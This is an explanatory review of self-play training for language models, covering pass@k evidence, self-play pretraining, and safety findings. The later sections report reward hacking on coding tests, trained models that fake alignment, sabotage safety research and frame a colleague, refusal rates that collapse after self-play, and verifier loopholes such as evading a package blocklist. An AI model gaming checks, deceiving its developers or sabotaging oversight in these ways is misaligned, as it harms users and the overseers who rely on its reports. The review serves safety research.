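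Another experiment used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player reaches a target by doing arithmetic with given numbers. With 8, 2 and 3 and a target of 7, one solution is 8/2 + 3. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) removed from the training set all puzzles with solutions of the form A/B + C or longer solutions built from it. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model still learned to use the pattern. The base model could write expressions of that form but very rarely did so for a puzzle they solved, even when the researchers drew 512 times as many samples as in training. Whether this counts as a new ability depends on whether knowing when to use a pattern is part of the ability, as it clearly is for someone who wants the puzzle solved.

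These results apply to RLVR on tasks the researchers designed. They don't show that self-play extends a model's abilities, but they make it more plausible that it could, since a proposer can write practice problems that combine skills in new ways.

### What self-play itself has shown

Chae and colleagues applied the pass@k test to AZR and found that, as with RLVR, the base models overtook the trained models at large k on two programming tests and AIME. But the base models' lead at large k wasn't statistically significant, which they take as a sign that self-play preserves the base model's range better than RLVR does. That conclusion goes too far, because tests this small could miss a real difference. Chae and colleagues also found that the AZR models' answers became less varied during training, which would tend to reduce the benefit of extra attempts.

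They also give a theoretical argument that AZR can never go beyond its base model. For each problem x, they treat a training step as multiplying the probability of every possible answer y by some weight w, then dividing by a constant Z so that the probabilities still add up to 1:

π_new(y | x) = π_old(y | x) · w(y, x) / Z(x)

An answer that starts with probability zero stays at zero. The algebra is right, but language models normally give every possible text some probability above zero, so this strict limit rules out almost nothing. Chae and colleagues therefore add a version for very unlikely answers, whose total probability can grow only by a limited factor in each step. But this growth compounds, so 2% per step over AZR's 500 steps would multiply a probability by about 20,000, raising it from one in a million to 2%.

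The formula also treats each problem separately, whereas a neural network uses the same weights for all of them. AZR never practises on AIME problems, so any change in its answers to them must come from practice on something else. The formula doesn't describe how that happens.

The best pass@k evidence for new ability in self-play comes from theorem proving. On miniF2F, the LeanWorkbook-only version of STP led its base model by 6.8 points with 128 attempts per statement and by 7.8 with 3,200, so the base model wasn't catching up. The base model gained only 2.9 points from this 25-fold increase in attempts. If each further 25-fold increase added the same amount, it would need roughly 18 million attempts per statement to match STP's score at 3,200. Lean checks every proof, so lucky guesses aren't a problem. But STP was also trained on human-written statements, so the test doesn't isolate the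 effect of its own conjectures.

Two other systems made progress on problems that an earlier model had failed to solve. SGS proved some theorems that ordinary reinforcement learning had missed, though luck may explain part of this. Sundaram and colleagues found that SOAR's practice questions roughly quadrupled first-attempt accuracy on MATH problems that the base model had failed 128 times. Questions from a proposer trained for one collection of problems also helped on others. But 128 failures don't prove that a model can't solve a problem, since a model with a 2% chance of success on each attempt would fail all 128 about 8% of the time. Sundaram and colleagues also describe SOAR as bringing out a latent ability to write useful practice questions.

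Self-play could also avoid the limit by training on answers that the model didn't write. Schröder (2026), in *The Frontier Must Grow*, had Qwen3-4B write short programs in Lua and predict what each would print. If the model mispredicted a program's output at least once in four attempts, the program went into the training set with the interpreter's output as the answer. The model learned by imitating these outputs, so it could learn from problems it had never solved. On 2,340 new programs, its accuracy rose from 8.3% to 16.7% over three rounds. Much of this gain came from having more data, since training once on the same number of programs written by the base model reached 14.6%. The same approach produced no gain on larger software tasks.

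It is still an open question whether much longer training would change these results. Yue and colleagues left that question to future work for RLVR. Chae and colleagues mention a system that rewrites existing human-written problems during training and improves pass@k even at large k, which suggests that new problems might help.

### What people still supply

Nobody collected problems or answers for AZR, but people supplied the Python language and the text used to train its base model. They also wrote the instructions for both roles, chose the three kinds of task, and set the rules for rejecting programs. Pu and colleagues describe self-play with the prompts, the program that runs the code, and the task filter all fixed while the two roles learn.

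Other systems use more:

| System | Starting model | What checks answers | Human material used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AZR | Pretrained Qwen2.5 or Llama | Python | One seed program |
| *CompassPlay*, code version | Pretrained Qwen2.5-Coder | Python | 32 MATH problems with solutions, for the proposer's reward |
| SOAR | Instruction-tuned Llama | Known answers, for the target problems only | Difficult competition problems with answers |
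| STP | A pretrained theorem prover | Lean | The Mathlib proof library and about 89,000 statements |
| SGS | A prover after reinforcement learning | Lean | 3,323 target theorems and the Guide's scoring rules |
| SSR | Meta's Code World Model | Software tests | Real software projects and their tests |
| SPICE | Pretrained language models | Comparison with the proposer's answer | 20,000 web documents |
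| R-Zero | Pretrained language models | Majority vote | None, apart from instructions |
| Minimo | Random weights | The Peano proof environment | The axioms of each subject |

Human-written tests also influence the design of these systems. For example, AZR has three kinds of task instead of four partly because of test scores. Choosing a design this way uses far less information than training on the tests, but the final design suits the tests partly because people used them to choose it. Schröder shows how misleading a reused test can be. He built his original exam from problems that the base model got wrong, and saw results on it before designing the final method. The first round of training seemed to produce a large gain on that exam but none on a new one.

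These inputs take different amounts of human work. People can write AZR's instructions and filter once and use them for any number of problems, while a human-written collection takes more work for every problem added. Self-play therefore avoids one of the main sources of human work in RLVR, even if it still depends on people in other ways. The dependence on pretraining is harder to assess because nobody can test AZR without it.

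### Starting from random weights

In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) started with no text and with two randomly initialised models instead of a pretrained one. Minimo had also started from random weights, but it began with the axioms of a particular subject. Here, one model writes short computer programs and the other tries to predict their output one byte (a number from 0 to 255) at a time. The researchers later tested the second model on text, images and sound, also stored as bytes.

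The programs run on a very simple universal machine, meaning one that could carry out any computation if it had unlimited time and memory. Its language is based on Brainfuck, which has eight instructions. For example:

```text
+[.++]
```

The first + changes a memory cell from 0 to 1. The brackets make a loop that prints the cell and adds 2 to it, so the output is 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. Cowsik and colleagues designed the machine to run every program, even one with unmatched brackets, so it needs no task filter.

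This isn't strictly self-play with verifiable rewards, because only the proposer learns from a reward. The solver learns as language models do in pretraining, by making the actual next byte more probable, and no verifier marks its answers as right or wrong.

#### Why not reward difficulty?

Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding programs whose output was hard to predict. But if a program reads random bytes and prints them, its output is as hard to predict as possible and stays that way, because there is no pattern to learn. AZR can at least withhold the reward when the solver never succeeds, and its filter rejects many random programs.

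They instead reward programs that would push the solver in the direction it has recently been learning. Let θ_now be the solver's current weights, θ_past its weights halfway back through training, and L(y) its average loss on a program's output y. Then the reward is:

r = | ∇L(y) · P(θ_past − θ_now) |

P adjusts each weight according to the size of its usual training steps. The reward resembles CompassPlay's, but it uses the solver's own recent progress instead of reference problems, so it needs no human-written examples.

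Suppose the solver has only two weights, and recent training has changed the first by 3 and left the second alone. Ignoring P, three programs might get these rewards:

| Program's output | Gradient | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A pattern the solver already knows | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Random bytes | (0, 2) | 0 |
| A new variation on a familiar pattern | (1, 0.5) | 3 |

Random bytes can produce a large gradient, but that gradient is unlikely to point in the same direction as hours or months of useful learning. Because of the absolute value, a program can also earn a reward if recent training has made its output harder to predict. This may help the solver recover what it has forgotten.

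The researchers chose this reward after trying several. They compared some using solvers with a million parameters, measuring the loss in bits per byte, where lower is better. Assigning equal probability to all 256 byte values gives a loss of 8.

| Test data | Chosen reward | Actual fall in loss after one step | Chosen reward, shuffled among programs | Random programs, no proposer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
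| Web text | 5.34 | 7.40 | 5.96 | 7.75 |
| Small photographs | 5.96 | 7.59 | 7.14 | 7.83 |
| Melodies | 2.20 | 4.14 | 3.26 | 7.09 |
| 8-bit audio | 2.27 | 3.67 | 2.91 | 3.93 |

Measuring how much the solver improved on each program worked poorly, perhaps because a single step is too noisy. The shuffled version, which gave each program another program's reward, still kept between 37% and 78% of the improvement over random programs, so much of the benefit doesn't depend on rewarding the right programs. Some of it may come from the system also reusing and slightly changing old programs.

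#### How far does it transfer?

As the researchers increased the compute, the solver got steadily better at predicting data it had never trained on. They fitted the loss with a power law:

L(C) = E + A · C^(−b)

C is the amount of compute, and E is the level that the loss approaches but never reaches. For text, b was 0.123, so ten times as much compute removes about a quarter of the remaining gap between the loss and E. For melodies, b was 0.249, and the same increase removes 44% of the gap. These rates are similar to or higher than published ones for models trained directly on each kind of data. The comparison is rough, though, because two ways of storing the same photographs gave values of b of 0.145 and 0.066. Models with similar rates can also have different losses, since E can be much higher for a model that has never seen the data.

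In the main comparison, a solver trained on random programs in the same language improved much more slowly than the self-play solver, so self-play adds something beyond access to a universal language. The self-play proposer had found a program for a Fibonacci-like sequence by round 512, while 164 million random programs, more than 53,000 rounds' worth, didn't include one. A third solver trained on sequences from random grammars that people had designed to resemble the structure of language. It beat self-play on text and code but did worse on images, music and audio.

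Some human data still influenced the result. Cowsik and colleagues chose the learning rate, batch size and two other settings by the average loss on web text and human DNA. They never trained on this data, but the good results on text are partly due to that choice. The results on images and music are less affected, because they didn't use images or music to choose the settings. People also added ten shortcuts to the language for common operations such as clearing a memory cell.

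Lower prediction loss doesn't show that a model can reason. The small solver's loss on text was 5.34 bits per byte, worse than the 4.5 or so achievable by knowing only how often each character appears in English. The closest thing to a test of ability was a set of simple puzzles, with a few examples in the prompt. After enough examples, the solver could almost always reverse a string or look up a value in a list, and it also learned to add two numbers. The puzzles did not include maths or programming problems like those in AZR's tests.

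Self-play of this kind also can't teach a model facts about the world, such as the capital of France. Cowsik and colleagues suggest using it before ordinary training instead. In one experiment, a model with 24.4 million parameters needed 421 million bytes of image data after self-play, compared with 588 million when starting from random weights, though the two ended with similar losses. These figures don't count the training done during self-play. All the models had fewer than 25 million parameters. AZR's main models are about 300 times larger, and it isn't known whether the benefit lasts at that size.

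## What are the safety risks when no person writes the problems?

Outside researchers tested four AZR models for safety, and all four gave more harmful answers after self-play. Nobody has shown that the self-written problems caused this, and training on other harmless maths and code problems can also weaken a model's refusals. The evidence for more dramatic risks, such as a model sabotaging its developers' work, comes from experiments without self-play.

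### What the verifier doesn't check

In AZR's sum problem, Python compares the solver's answer with 13. A correct answer gets the same reward whether the solver traced the loop, guessed, or filled its reasoning with plans to mislead the reader. The update then makes the whole response more likely, including the reasoning, which Python doesn't check. Remarks that don't affect success should roughly average out, because they appear in both right and wrong attempts. But training strengthens any habit that raises the success rate, regardless of the habit's other effects.

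A check on the final answer also doesn't detect side effects. If the correct answer is 13, a program that returns 13 and deletes a file will pass. AZR bars certain packages partly for this reason, but a search for barred names can miss a name that the program assembles from two pieces of text.

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, work out when RLVR would make a model less safe. Let g be the chance that a line of reasoning leads to a right answer, s the chance that it is safe, and β the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. The best policy multiplies the original probability of each line of reasoning by w = e^(g/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. The average safety rate changes by at most

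|Cov(s, w)| / E[w]

where the covariance and the average are taken over the original model's responses. If success and safety are unrelated, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change. But suppose a model is equally likely to use a careful method that works half the time or a reckless shortcut that always works. With β = 0.5, training raises the share of reckless responses from 50% to 73%, even if the verifier never makes a mistake.

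This result doesn't guarantee anything for AZR, which has no such penalty. It also treats each prompt separately, as Chae and colleagues' formula does, so it can't predict how training on code puzzles will change a model's answer to a request for malware.

### What people no longer control

People who collect problems can read them before training, remove some, and add examples of requests that the model should refuse. An AZR run can produce up to 96,000 proposals without anyone reading one. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) lists this loss of control over the data as one of the main differences between self-improving systems and ordinary fine-tuning.

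People also have less say in what the model becomes good at. Chen and colleagues note in their survey that a better verifier doesn't settle which problems are worth working on. AZR's designers still made part of that choice, but Zhao and colleagues suggest that a future system could learn for itself how to turn proposals into valid problems. According to the survey, the safety stakes are highest when a system changes its own evaluator and no person reviews the result. In nearly all the work it covers, people still audit the outcomes.

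### Safety tests before and after self-play

Shao and colleagues, a different group from the one behind *Spurious Rewards*, compared four published AZR models with the Qwen2.5 models they started from, using four safety tests. Three of the tests contain many kinds of harmful requests: 400 in HarmBench, 300 in HEx-PHI and about 21,000 in SALAD-Bench. The fourth, RedCode-Gen, contains 160 requests for malicious code, and they ran it only on the coder models. The table gives the percentage of safe answers (for RedCode-Gen, refusals) before and after self-play.

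| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | – |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

All 14 scores fell. SALAD-Bench has so many requests that their selection can't explain drops of six to nine points. In a separate experiment, Shao and colleagues ran AZR's training on the two 7B models for 200 steps and tested them on HarmBench every ten steps. The share of safe answers declined gradually.

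The most striking result is on RedCode-Gen, where the 7B coder model refused 50 of the 160 requests before self-play and only one afterwards. AZR gives a solver a negative reward when it declines to answer a puzzle, so the model may simply have learned always to attempt the task. Useless code also counts as a failure to refuse, so the model did not necessarily write 159 working pieces of malware.

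All four starting models were base models, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants. A base model's answer can count as "safe" because it rambles and never reaches the harmful part, so some of the drop in safe answers may come from the trained models answering more clearly.

Shao and colleagues also tested SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer by practising tasks that another model writes. On 140 risky tasks, its rate of unsafe actions rose from 39.5% to 55.3% after training. It also carried out some harmful instructions that it had refused before training.

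### Did self-written problems cause the decline?

Shao and colleagues examined the problems and solutions from an AZR run and found only ordinary coding tasks. They then trained the original 7B coder model to imitate the correct solutions. The model's HarmBench score fell from 70.5% to 52.25%, compared with a drop of seven points in self-play. The training method therefore matters a great deal for safety, even when the problems are the same.

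The missing comparison is with a model that started from the same weights, was trained by reinforcement learning on human-written problems, and was given the same safety tests. Cho and colleagues come closest, having used five sets of harmful prompts to test six models trained with RLVR on human-collected maths or code problems. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 4, the average score changed by −0.02 after RLVR, compared with +0.83 for two models trained to imitate worked reasoning.

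However, the average for RLVR combines rises and falls. On the largest set, with 1,000 prompts, the share of harmful answers rose by 0.6 to 5.8 points for four of the six models. It fell by 10 and 25 points for the other two, which both started from a maths-specialised model that had given harmful answers 63% of the time. SimpleRL-Zoo, which has the same starting model as one of the AZR models, was among the four that got worse. Its share of harmful answers rose by 2.1 points, which is less than the drops in AZR's safety scores, but the two were tested on different requests.

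*Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes models that, after harmless maths or coding training, reason themselves out of refusing harmful requests. Self-play may therefore be no worse for safety than RLVR on human problems, or it may be somewhat worse, and existing tests don't show which.

### When a model learns to cheat on its tests

A model can sometimes pass coding tests without solving the problem. A November 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues examined what else a model learns when training rewards this. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes how they used reinforcement learning to train models on coding tasks with known loopholes. Models that learned to exploit these loopholes also misbehaved in other settings. They pretended to share their developers' aims, sabotaged safety research and cooperated with malicious users.

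Inoculation prompting was the most effective mitigation. A system prompt told the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable. The model still exploited the loopholes, but it didn't start misbehaving in other ways. This suggests that much of the harm comes from the model associating the exploit with wrongdoing.

Jose and Stastny reproduced both findings with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so an honest solution would fail. The prompt described how to pass by ending the program before any test ran or by storing the expected outputs. In runs where the model learned to hack, it did so in nearly every attempt by the end, and its scores for wider misalignment rose. In one evaluation, the model acts as a trading assistant and can frame a human colleague for breaking the rules. Misalignment didn't rise this way in runs where the model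 never learned to hack, and inoculation prompting kept it close to the level in those runs.

Jose and Stastny note that another replication found no measurable benefit from the mitigation. They also tried to inoculate the model in advance by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The model endorsed this view when asked, but after learning to hack it was more misaligned than models trained without the documents. Learning to hack doesn't always lead to wider misbehaviour, since some other open models have learned to hack and shown little or none.

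None of these experiments used self-play. For the finding to apply to self-play, the verifier would need a loophole, the model would have to find it without being told, and training would have to reward exploiting it often enough to form a habit. The model would probably also have to associate the loophole with cheating.

The first three conditions are plausible. For example, AZR's published check might accept an answer that calls the program instead of predicting its output. The proposer's reward could make this worse. The proposer would earn close to the maximum for a problem that is nearly impossible to solve without cheating but has a loophole that the solver finds in a quarter of its attempts. The solver's update would then reinforce the attempts that used the loophole.

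The last condition is harder to judge. Long theorems that join claims with "or" exploit the proposer's reward, but they are valid, so a model might not associate them with cheating. The safety tests of AZR models don't settle this, because they measured willingness to help with harmful requests, not sabotage or deception.

### The "uh-oh moment"

Zhao and colleagues gave the name "uh-oh moment" to a piece of reasoning from their Llama-3.1-8B run. At step 132, while proposing a problem, the model planned a "ludicrous and convoluted" Python function. It wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans".

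The instructions explain most of this. They call for a difficult puzzle for a "test subject" and describe it as an I.Q. test, so a plan to outsmart someone is a reasonable response. The comment about less intelligent humans is stranger, but the example contains only a plan for a hard puzzle and no harmful action.

By step 132, the run could have produced about 25,000 proposals and nearly 230,000 solver responses, most of which were used only to measure how hard the new problems were. Zhao and colleagues mention several worrying cases but don't say how many they found or how many responses they read. They also don't report giving the same instructions to the untrained Llama model, or to one trained on human-written problems. Without these controls, we can't tell whether self-play made such remarks more common. The example does show that disturbing text can appear in a run where it has no effect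 on the rewards. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the method still needs oversight, and they list its safe management as a problem they did not address.

### The advantages of fixed checks and logs

Self-play with a verifier avoids the errors of a learned reward model, and Zhao and colleagues give this as a reason to learn from a real environment. A fixed check can still have loopholes, but they are repeatable. Once someone finds one, they can correct the check and rerun it on the old answers.

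The problems are also easy to record. In AZR they are short programs, and Zhao and colleagues released their code, models and training logs. Anyone with such logs can search them for programs that access files, or for answers that call the function whose output the model should predict. Pretraining text is harder to check because there is far more of it and it is seldom public. But reading the problems can't replace testing the model. Safety scores fell even though Shao and colleagues found nothing harmful in the problems they examined.

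### Safeguards for a self-play run

Generated programs should run in a sandbox, an isolated environment with strict limits on computing power, memory, files and network access. Shao and colleagues put this first in their checklist for self-improving agents. A sandbox is safer than a list of banned packages because its limits apply however a program is written. The marking code and stored answers should be outside the sandbox, where the solver's programs can't change them.

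Audits of generated problems should include a random sample, which will reveal common faults. They should also cover the problems that earned the proposer the most reward and correct answers reached with unusually little reasoning, because loopholes are more likely there.

Researchers can test a model's safety between rounds of training. Testing on all 400 HarmBench requests every ten steps would take 20,000 responses over a 500-step AZR run, about 2% of the number the run itself can generate. If the score drops, they can return to an earlier checkpoint or try to repair the model. Shao and colleagues trained the 7B base version of AZR on 1,000 pairs of answers chosen for safety, which raised its HarmBench score from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the original 64.0%. This repair also brings back human data and supervision.

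During training, researchers can compare the verifier's marks with a second check that doesn't affect the reward, such as a hidden set of tests. If the marks rise but scores on the second check don't, the solver has probably found a loophole. The most direct remedy is to close it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compares other remedies, including inoculation prompting and penalties for attempts that a detector flags. It tests them on Qwen3-4B, in one task where the model can overwrite its tests and another that partly rewards flattery in medical conversations. The best remedies performed about as well as training without the loophole. But penalties work only when the detector flags the hack, and Jose and Stastny warn that inoculation prompts can make a model learn to hack faster.
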